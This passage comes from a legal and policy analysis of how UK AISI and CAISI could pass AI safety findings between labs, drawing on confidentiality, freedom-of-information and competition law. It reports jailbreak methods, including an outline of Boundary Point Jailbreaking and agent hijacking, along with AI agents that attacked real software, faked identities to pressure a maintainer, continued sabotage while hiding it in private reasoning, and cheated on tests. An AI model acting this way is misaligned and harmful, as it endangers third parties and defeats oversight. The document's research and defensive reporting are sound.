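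English law may also protect information that the institute produced itself. In *R (Ingenious Media) v HMRC* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that a senior tax official had breached the tax authority's duty of confidence by telling journalists about a company's film investment schemes. The court described a general duty that public bodies owe both to the person who supplied confidential information and to the person it concerns. Unlike the tax authority, UK AISI gets its access by agreement, but it still does so as part of a public function. Lab A could therefore claim that the duty covers its test results, whoever produced them. The claim would be weaker for a general attack method, which concerns lab A only because it worked on lab A's model.

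The institute could defend a disclosure by showing that it served the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), former employees of a breathalyser manufacturer gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication, although the company had done nothing wrong, because inaccurate machines could lead to wrongful convictions. An AI safeguard that fails dangerously raises a similar concern.

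Whether a disclosure is lawful also depends on who receives it. In *W v Egdell* (1989), a psychiatrist examined a patient who had killed several people, and sent his report to the hospital and the Home Office against the patient's wishes. The Court of Appeal accepted this because there was a real danger to the public and he had told only the responsible authorities. In *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers* (1984), the same court stopped a newspaper from publishing secretly recorded calls that allegedly revealed breaches of racing rules, because the newspaper could have served the public interest by going to the police or the Jockey Club.

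These cases favour a short private message to the people at lab B who can fix the problem. The defence looks strong if the attack extracts instructions for a biological weapon from a product already in public use. It would be much weaker for a finding that a model exaggerates its success at office tasks. English courts also give extra weight to an express contractual promise of confidence. UK AISI would have to decide whether to warn lab B before knowing whether a judge would agree.

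Wrongly disclosing a finding would be less likely to lead to prosecution in Britain than in the US, because Britain has no general counterpart to the American Trade Secrets Act. Official secrets law could still apply to findings about defence or intelligence. Lab A's normal remedy would be an injunction or damages.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 would not prevent UK AISI from warning lab B, because section 78 preserves public bodies' existing powers to disclose information. Like its American counterpart, the Act distinguishes between information supplied to a public body and information the body produces. Section 41 exempts information obtained from someone else if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests, whatever their source. UK AISI could therefore use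 section 43 to withhold its own test results, but only if secrecy serves the public interest better than release. Section 24 offers similar protection for national security.

### Competition law

Competition law probably wouldn't stop either institute from relaying a technical warning. The US Supreme Court held in *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004) that the main American antitrust statute doesn't apply to the federal government. The British ban on anti-competitive agreements applies to "undertakings", bodies engaged in economic activity, and a ministry that tests models for public safety almost certainly isn't one.

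The labs themselves are still subject to competition law, even when information passes between them through a third party. In 2006, the Court of Appeal upheld findings that the retailers Argos and Littlewoods had coordinated toy prices through their supplier, Hasbro. An institute would create a similar risk if its warnings let labs learn one another's prices or launch dates, or helped them agree to delay their products. The American cybersecurity act has an antitrust exemption, but the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* limits it to exchanges between private entities about cyber threats. The exemption doesn't cover prices or future competitive plans. A warning can describe the attack and suggest a fix without including either.

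### An invented case with four responses

Suppose an institute is testing an unreleased model from lab A. Its staff find that they can get past a safeguard by spreading a harmful request over a long series of innocent-looking questions. They devised the attack themselves, without using lab A's documents, and they suspect it works on lab B's model, which is already on sale. Lab A refuses to let them tell anyone. Its agreement with the institute clearly protects what lab A supplied but is vague about test results.

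**Warning lab B and naming lab A** is the hardest response to defend. It reveals that lab A has an unreleased model and that the model's safeguard has a weakness, and a competitor could exploit both facts. In the US, the Trade Secrets Act would probably apply, and the stricter CRADA rule might too if a court treated the result as derived from lab A's model. In Britain, the institute would need the public-interest defence. It would be difficult to show that naming lab A was necessary, because lab B can repair its filter without knowing whose model failed first. The main uncertainty is whether the result is still confidential. If lab A had already released the model and users had posted the same attack online, the institute would have much less to keep secret.

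**The institute could warn lab B without naming lab A.** The warning would then contain little more than the institute's own method. If CAISI's agreement is a CRADA, the director may choose not to protect information that government staff produced, and the link to lab A's operations under the Trade Secrets Act is weaker. English law also offers some support. In *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics* (1999), the Court of Appeal found no breach of confidence where pharmacists sold prescription data without patients' names. But that case was about privacy, and a commercial secret can keep its value without the owner's name. Lab B might also guess the source, since only a few companies submit models of this kind, especially if the warning arrives shortly before lab A's expected launch. The agreement could still forbid the warning if its terms cover everything the institute learns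 during a test.

**The safest option legally is to run the same test on lab B's model and report only that result.** Lab B learns about a flaw in its own model and sees the questions that exposed it, which is enough to start a repair, but it learns nothing about lab A. The American Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosure, so using the finding internally to choose a test should fall outside it. English law also restricts the unauthorised *use* of confidential information, and lab A's agreement might too. Lab A could therefore object that the institute chose the test because of what it had learned from lab A's model. The institute would have a good answer if it ran the test on every model as part of its standard tests, since it would then have tested lab B's model anyway.

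The retest does need lab B's cooperation. The institute could try the attack through the public version of lab B's product, but labs' terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so it should ask first. Lab B might refuse, or negotiating access might take weeks while its customers remain exposed. And if the first attempt fails, the institute may not warn lab B about a variation that would have worked.

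**Publishing the general method** treats all labs equally, so it raises little concern about favouring one competitor, and it reaches small developers that have no agreement with either institute. The duties to lab A are much the same as for an anonymous private warning, because the institute still has to leave out lab A's name, its results and anything it supplied. In Britain, though, the public-interest defence becomes harder to use if a court decides that the method is lab A's confidential information. As in *Francome*, the court could ask why the institute told everyone when it could have told only those able to act. CAISI would also have to check whether the June 2026 pause on its public reports covers a paper that describes an attack without naming a model. The larger risk is that publication also informs attackers, which neither the duty of confidence nor the Trade Secrets Act addresses.

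## Who is told when an institute finds a flaw?

In the documented cases, the institute reports the flaw to the lab that made the model, and that lab usually decides what to tell the public. Partner institutes and security agencies are sometimes told as well. No published account describes any of them passing a flaw on to a second lab, although UK AISI did tell OpenAI something about another lab's models in August 2026. Many of the accounts come from the labs themselves, which have more reason to write about flaws they fixed than about those they didn't.

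### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked. In July 2025, the staff attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws in one business day, the fastest documented repair.

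CAISI's staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because the product's other protections would block an attack. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. (CyberScoop attributes the early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI in its own post.) An institute deciding whether a flaw is worth mentioning to other labs could similarly dismiss one that is dangerous only when combined with something else.

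CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 12 September in its post, which left out the working details. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), released on 25 September by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirmed the work but referred readers to the companies' websites for the specifics.

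A warning in July would have been of limited but real use to other labs. They had nothing to repair, because the two software flaws were in OpenAI's product, and agent hijacking was already a known technique. But it was new that hijacking could turn apparently harmless software flaws into a working attack, and any lab with its own agent could have checked for the same problem. OpenAI's post doesn't mention CAISI telling anyone else, so other labs may have had to wait about two months to read about it.

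### Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

UK AISI's work with OpenAI ran for longer and covered many smaller problems. In May 2025 the institute's staff began looking for ways past the safeguards that stop OpenAI's products from helping with biological weapons, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the models it uses to monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so they could keep testing.

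UK AISI's testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a safeguard for a wide range of harmful requests. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. The two teams met roughly once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August, and each time OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, UK AISI attacked it again. Some of the reports led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, the models that screen conversations for harmful content. Others led it to change product settings that had let harmful material in or out unchecked. OpenAI doesn't say how long each repair took, but it reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

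Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave the testers versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with the design of the safeguards and a record of known weaknesses. The testers could also see the classifier's score for each attempt, which showed them whether an attack was getting closer to succeeding.

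The testers got past the safeguards in several ways. Some attacks hid instructions in the text that the classifier was checking, while others disguised a harmful request or broke it into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built a system that improved attacks automatically. Anthropic patched the hidden-instruction weaknesses. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same type. When it published its account, it was still using a more recent jailbreak to improve its defences. Like OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't say how long its repairs took, though it mentions daily contact with the institutes during critical phases.

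The two projects overlapped, and some of the same people at UK AISI probably worked on both. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a single team that works with model providers to find weaknesses. A member of that team who had just beaten OpenAI's classifiers would naturally try something similar on Anthropic's. If it worked, Anthropic would receive a report about its own system and might never learn where the idea came from. Findings may therefore already pass between labs this way, without anyone passing on a warning. The labs' accounts don't describe this, but the labs wouldn't necessarily have noticed it.

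But not every attack would work on other labs' models. Anthropic describes some of the successful disguises as tailored to its own defences. And a tester who learned a trick from one lab's confidential documents might not be free to use it elsewhere.

The institutes describe the purpose of this work differently. UK AISI wants to help leading developers secure "their systems", which suggests separate help for each lab. According to NIST, President Trump assigned CAISI to work with American developers to protect "the private sector" from AI security risks. A CAISI official who wanted to warn a second lab could cite that broader aim, though it comes from a policy plan and wouldn't override the Trade Secrets Act.

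### Jailbreaks and misbehaviour in 2026

By 2026, some of UK AISI's results were appearing in system cards, the documents labs publish about how they tested new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, released in April, has separate sections on the two institutes' tests of the model's hacking ability. UK AISI also tested the safeguards meant to stop customers from misusing that ability. The Decoder reported that UK AISI's staff needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. OpenAI updated the safeguards in response, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final version worked.

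Something similar happened with GPT-5.6 in July. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, according to a summary of the system card by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release, but UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones. Such a repair blocks the reported attacks but may leave close variations open. If so, a very specific warning would also be less useful to a second lab, which might block only the attack described and assume it was safe.

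The GPT-5.6 card also covers findings that no lab could fix in a day, including one about capability. The most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in.

The card also reports UK AISI's tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol would deliberately do poor work when asked to help with AI safety research. The testers found no confirmed case of it starting such sabotage by itself. When they placed it in the middle of a task where sabotage had already begun, it actively continued in about 1% of attempts. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but didn't tell the user. It also tried to cheat in 12% of samples from the hacking tests, slightly less often than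 GPT-5.5.

OpenAI published these results along with UK AISI's caution that the model sometimes showed awareness of being tested, which makes low rates of misbehaviour less reassuring. OpenAI had given UK AISI the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the earlier models, so comparisons between them are also uncertain. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, found an unusually high rate of cheating in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI suggested that training the model to be more persistent might have contributed. If so, other labs that train for persistence should look for the same problem.

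In spring 2026, as part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute also tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 for research sabotage. Because the institute runs this kind of test on both companies' models, its staff can see which problems the two labs share.

A lab can also reuse old findings. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra, which it described in September 2026, against jailbreaks that testers had found earlier. Each report to OpenAI can therefore protect several generations of its models. A competitor with the same weakness benefits only if it learns of the jailbreak some other way.

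### The incident of July 2026

One finding in 2026 involved two labs, so UK AISI could hardly explain it to one without mentioning the other. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs.

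Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in a single run. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm and couldn't be certain when the agents understood they were acting outside a simulation.

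The July system card for GPT-5.6 mentions that the model, faced with an impossible task, ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at UK AISI. This was probably a separate event from the two-lab incident, and an earlier one, since OpenAI didn't learn of that incident until August. UK AISI still left internet access open for the later evaluation. It has since acknowledged that it was too slow to reconsider this practice as models became more capable. So a finding from one lab's model may not quickly change how staff handle another lab's model, even within the same institute.

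The institute told several parties, in the following order:

- **28 July:** UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. Later that day the institute briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.
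- **Before 4 August:** It notified GitHub, the website that hosts the open-source project, and worked with GitHub to alert the users whom the agent had contacted.
- **3 August:** It informed OpenAI, as OpenAI (2026) recounts in a post about outside cyber evaluations.
- **4 August:** It published its report, naming both labs and both models.

Neither UK AISI's report nor OpenAI's post gives the date when Anthropic learned of the incident. OpenAI learned of it six days after the first alert, much later than in the ChatGPT Agent case, when CAISI reported the attack immediately. UK AISI spent several days reviewing all the runs and may not have noticed OpenAI's small part in the incident straight away, which could explain the delay.

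On 3 August UK AISI told OpenAI that models from "another lab" had also gone beyond the scope of the test. This counts in part as an onward warning, because UK AISI was telling one lab about a finding in a competitor's model. But it is a weak example, since OpenAI's own model was involved and the finding about Anthropic was public a day later. OpenAI's post doesn't mention Anthropic, so it is also unclear whether UK AISI named Anthropic to OpenAI privately.

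UK AISI would have found it difficult to leave the other lab out. GPT-5.6 Sol had found and reused a GitHub token, a credential that works like a password, which the other lab's agent, Mythos 5, had left in public view. Mythos 5 had also posted messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. OpenAI couldn't have understood its model's behaviour without some information about the other agent. As labs' agents meet more often online, institutes will probably face more findings that they can't easily separate by company.

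In the same week a private tester, like the public one, mentioned other labs to OpenAI while explaining an incident involving OpenAI's own models. On 29 July Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations for OpenAI, notified OpenAI that the lab's models had reached the public internet because of a mistake in the test environment. One model had broken into a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. OpenAI adds that Irregular "also communicated about related incidents involving other labs".

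Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 78 of the 122 runs, and five models that UK AISI doesn't name in its post accounted for the other 44. If any of those five came from a third lab, that lab had good reason to want an early warning even though its model had behaved properly, because its next model might behave as Mythos 5 had. UK AISI doesn't mention contacting such a lab privately. It says it published the post partly to help others learn from the incident.

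GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which develops AI models itself and has agreements with both institutes. When UK AISI notified GitHub, it therefore told a company owned by one lab about harmful activity by other labs' models before it told the public. The notice was meant only to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the people affected, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the information reached Microsoft's model developers. Still, UK AISI evidently believed it could share what outsiders needed to protect themselves. The legal case for doing so was unusually strong, since the agents had acted on GitHub's own site and GitHub could see much of the activity itself.

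The repairs took longer than in the ChatGPT Agent case and involved the testers as well as the labs. UK AISI said it was adding tighter network controls and monitoring that could block an agent's actions in real time. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside tests, including how testers should notify it of incidents. It also planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to discuss safer testing, where they could compare such incidents directly. At the end of August, Anthropic described its own changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

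On 23 October, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of what had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation, which the researchers also ran on other labs' models. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other providers' models.

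This resembles the legally safest way to warn lab B, which is to retest lab B's model, except that UK AISI didn't need to hide where the idea came from because it had already named Anthropic in August. Järviniemi and colleagues don't say in their summary whether the institute told the other providers before publishing. If it did, those labs would have received a private report about their own models, prompted by a competitor's failure.

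In a post of 28 September, UK AISI also reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, as Mythos 5 had tried to do.) OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be correct, since the two organisations used different tests. But another lab that relied only on the developer's overall assessment would get a more reassuring picture than one that also read the institute's.

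### The partner institute

UK AISI and CAISI began sharing access to models long before the current agreements with labs. In April 2024 they announced a partnership that covered joint tests, exchanges of expert staff, and shared research insights and model access, according to the AI Security Institute. They published their first joint results on an unreleased model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, and their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

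Both institutes carried out these tests, so both governments knew from the start about any flaw they found. Competitors could read the published reports, but only after both models were on sale.

The partnership continued after both institutes changed their names. NIST said the 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems was done in partnership with UK AISI. In its account, Anthropic often credits "government red-teamers" with a discovery without naming the country, which suggests that the two teams worked so closely that the distinction didn't matter much to the lab.

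In July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. This supports the idea that the June pause on CAISI's public reports didn't cover Chinese models, though UK AISI may have published the results on its own website without CAISI also publishing them.

A finding could reach a second lab through this partnership without either institute sending a warning. For example, UK AISI might find a universal jailbreak in lab A's model and share it with CAISI. CAISI's staff could then include it in their next test of lab B's model and tell lab B that its safeguard failed. The partnership would be most useful for a lab that works with only one of the institutes. For instance, xAI has signed with CAISI but isn't among the labs whose memoranda Britain has published. The published accounts of the joint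 work don't describe a finding reaching a second lab this way, and an outsider would find it hard to detect.

An institute can share a finding with its partner more easily than with a competing lab, but doing so wouldn't remove lab A's protection, and the partner may be no freer to pass the finding on. If UK AISI had promised to keep the finding within the two governments, CAISI couldn't tell lab B without damaging the partnership, and the Trade Secrets Act could still restrict what CAISI's employees disclosed.

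### The international network

UK AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where government institutes compare how they test AI. According to UK AISI, the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on shared best practice. A year earlier, UK AISI reported on a joint exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

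These activities spread testing methods more than findings about particular labs. A better method can still help a second lab indirectly, if that lab's national institute adopts it and uses it to find a flaw. But that could take months, and a safeguard bypass may need a response within days. A lab also has good reason to object to sharing details of an unrepaired flaw with many governments, since each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

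UK AISI has separate partnerships with some other countries. In May 2026 it agreed with the Australian AI Safety Institute to collaborate on evaluation practices and share research findings. "Research findings" could mean anything from a published paper to confidential test results, so the phrase isn't good evidence that UK AISI tells its Australian counterpart about flaws in unreleased models. In June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety and security. None of these arrangements states a role for warning companies.

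### Security agencies

The institute's same-day briefing to the NCSC is the clearest documented case of an institute telling a security agency about an AI test. A quick briefing made sense because an agent in a government facility had tried to attack real software and nobody yet knew how far it had got. The NCSC could help assess the danger to the public, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could mainly explain or change their models.

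The NCSC does have ways to warn companies. UK AISI's incident report encourages organisations to join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which notifies them of possible threats to their networks. A lab could presumably sign up, but the service is meant for problems such as an infected machine rather than a jailbreak that makes a chatbot give dangerous answers. The NCSC also publishes guidance on preparing for AI's growing hacking ability, but this helps potential victims of an attack more than it helps a lab with a weak safeguard.

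In the US, security agencies can learn of a flaw during the test if specialists from the TRAINS Taskforce take part. Those specialists' agencies could have contacts at another lab and a strong reason to protect it, especially if the government uses that lab's products. They could also prefer to keep quiet because the finding is classified or because an intelligence agency wants to use the flaw.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic to build a classifier that identifies potentially dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic then said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

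Under this plan, Anthropic itself offered other labs a defence that worked, rather than details of a weakness in its own model. It could choose what to include, and because the information was its own, it had no confidentiality promise to keep. Agencies have neither advantage when they hold a lab's secrets, so a lab that agrees to tell its competitors directly may be able to warn them sooner than any official who knows about the flaw.

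## Which findings have reached other labs so far?

Labs have learned about one another's models mainly from what the institutes publish. Most of that describes how capable the models are, and little of it would help another lab fix anything. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best-documented private notice of a shared weakness before UK AISI published the finding in February 2026. But UK AISI had found the weakness in both companies' safeguards, so each was learning about its own problem.

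The institutes know much more than they have made public. UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests, according to its parent ministry's annual report, as cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Public accounts describe only a few of them in detail.

### Private warnings

The weakness Anthropic and OpenAI shared was in the classifiers that screen conversations with their models. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published on 17 February 2026, describes an automated attack on these classifiers. The attacker looks for a string of text that, placed in front of a harmful question, makes the classifier treat the question as harmless. A good classifier blocks nearly every attempt and gives no other feedback, so the attacker can't tell whether a small change to the string helped.

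UK AISI's method avoids this problem by starting with easier targets, in which random characters replace part of the harmful question. At each stage, it selects targets that the classifier blocks only some of the time, because even a slight improvement in the string is detectable on those targets. It then moves to harder targets until the string works on the full question.

Human testers had spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. The automated method raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with basic prompting techniques added. It cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. The average score was 75.6% against the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5, and that attack cost about $210.

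UK AISI shared the results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing, and each company developed measures against the attack. UK AISI doesn't say when it shared the results or what each company received. If it sent both companies a draft of the paper, Anthropic would have seen how OpenAI's classifier performed, and OpenAI would have seen Anthropic's scores. That would technically have warned each company about a problem in the other's product, but neither needed the warning because its own product had the same problem.

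A third lab with a similar classifier was in a worse position. UK AISI's post doesn't mention telling anyone else in advance, so such a lab may have learned of the attack only when the post was published. It could immediately use one piece of advice from the post, which was to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. The attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries, and the repeated flags would probably get an ordinary OpenAI account banned, though the accounts UK AISI used were exempt from bans.

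But the third lab couldn't easily find out whether its own classifier was vulnerable. UK AISI withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the algorithm to avoid helping attackers. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with UK AISI's help, and a lab working only from the public version would presumably need longer. A short private message wouldn't have been enough for a finding this complicated, and the lab would have needed continuing help from the people who devised the attack.

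The other partial example is UK AISI's message to OpenAI on 3 August 2026, in which it mentioned another lab's models. UK AISI published its full report on the July incident the next day.

Official descriptions of UK AISI's work are too broad to establish whether there have been other cases. In a factsheet about the institute's testing, the UK government says that findings feed into "day‑to‑day engagement with AI companies", security partners and foreign counterparts. That could include warning lab B about a flaw in lab A's model, or it could mean only telling each lab about its own model, as the more detailed accounts describe.

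Neither the February notice nor the August message shows an institute telling a lab about a flaw it had found only in a competitor's model. Parliamentary answers, testimony or interviews with staff might still reveal such a case. A successful private warning would leave little public trace, because the lab could fix the problem without announcing it and the institute would want to protect its source. Even published findings are hard for outsiders to follow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of UK AISI's team said that information about jailbreaks is scattered across system cards, academic reports and social media, and that the findings often point to different conclusions.

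Some evidence also suggests that UK AISI has no routine private channel to labs whose models aren't involved. When it has wanted other labs to know something, it has published it. It released the attack on classifiers to inform everyone who builds, deploys or evaluates AI systems, and it disclosed the July 2026 incident so that others could learn from it. Both posts list people whom UK AISI told before publication, but neither mentions briefing uninvolved labs, as one of them might well have done if such briefings had taken place. Officials could still have phoned other labs occasionally.

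### Reports that name the model

Public reports on named models give rival labs precise information, but usually about capabilities. The most recent is UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates a company network. It has stronger security than the institute's earlier ranges and, unlike them, contains no weakness planted for the models to find. UK AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

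Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

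Other labs could read this report 18 days after UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had released the model by then, but they could try the public version only with its safeguards on. UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so its report gave competitors a measurement they couldn't easily have made.

A lab that expects to match GPT-6.2 Astra within months can now plan safeguards for a model that capable. It can't tell from the report whether its current model is already at that level, because the published results cover only OpenAI's models. UK AISI expects to test other labs' models. A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so other labs shouldn't rely too heavily on the exact success rate.

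The models' methods may be as informative as their scores. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin reports that the institute hadn't seen this behaviour in its ranges before. Another lab could look for it in its own test records without access to Zero Energy.

Some earlier reports did include several labs' models. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute published results for Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The report's chart of these results also names OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4. Any lab that read the report, including OpenAI, could therefore compare the two companies' models on a test that neither had designed.

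Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that UK AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. The institute also thinks hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

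That conclusion is probably more useful to a third lab than either model's score. A lab that trains its model to write software and work independently should expect the model to get better at hacking, even if nobody there intended it. If UK AISI had seen only Anthropic's results, it could have attributed the jump to something peculiar to Anthropic's training. It needed access to both companies' models to see the pattern, which it could then share without revealing how either company had built its model.

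The report on the July 2026 incident was faster and more practical. UK AISI published it a week after detecting the problem and described its own mistakes. In some runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. The institute also hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did on the internet. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

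Any lab that runs similar tests could check its own prompts and network settings that day. On 1 October UK AISI published a follow-up, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It now had the promised network controls and monitoring in place and was resuming most of its evaluation work. It described the changes in the hope of helping others who do similar work.

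UK AISI could be this specific partly because much of the information belonged to it, so it didn't need a lab's permission to describe a mistake in its own prompt. But these lessons are mainly about how to run a test safely. The findings most worth sharing quickly, such as safeguard bypasses that work across models, appear in public reports without the details needed to reproduce them, if they appear at all.

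### Models that anyone can download

The models CAISI has criticized most directly in public are Chinese. Many of these are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and run such a model, so CAISI can test it without the developer's consent or confidential material, and has no promise of confidentiality to keep.

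CAISI's first evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, covered several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that same month, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models.

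These results are specific, but many of them measure the competition between America and China. An American lab could use them to judge how soon a Chinese rival might catch up. But learning that DeepSeek's models are less popular or cost more to run wouldn't help the lab find a flaw in its own models.

The assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 covers safeguards in more detail. CAISI found that the model would help develop cyber exploits, which are working methods of attacking a software flaw, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But it seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. A lab that wanted to know why could download GLM-5.2 and study it, which it couldn't do with a competitor's closed model.

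Z.ai could also use the assessment to improve its next model, but it couldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded. CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist attack. Z.ai has no announced agreement with CAISI, so it may have learned of the results only when they were published. In that case, Z.ai and its competitors got the same information at the same time.

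In the institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, the safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. NIST published the assessment on its website, so CAISI evidently reported on at least one Chinese model despite the June pause.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 got to step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, and GLM-5.2 got to step 11, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps as a group. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore see how Kimi K3 had performed but couldn't compare their own models with each other from the group average. UK AISI had already published such comparisons elsewhere, so the grouping didn't hide much in this case.

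The leading labs can also use results on open-weight models to estimate how long a dangerous skill will remain confined to closed models, where the developer can monitor use and ban accounts. UK AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautioned that the finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will also match the more recent jumps in capability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

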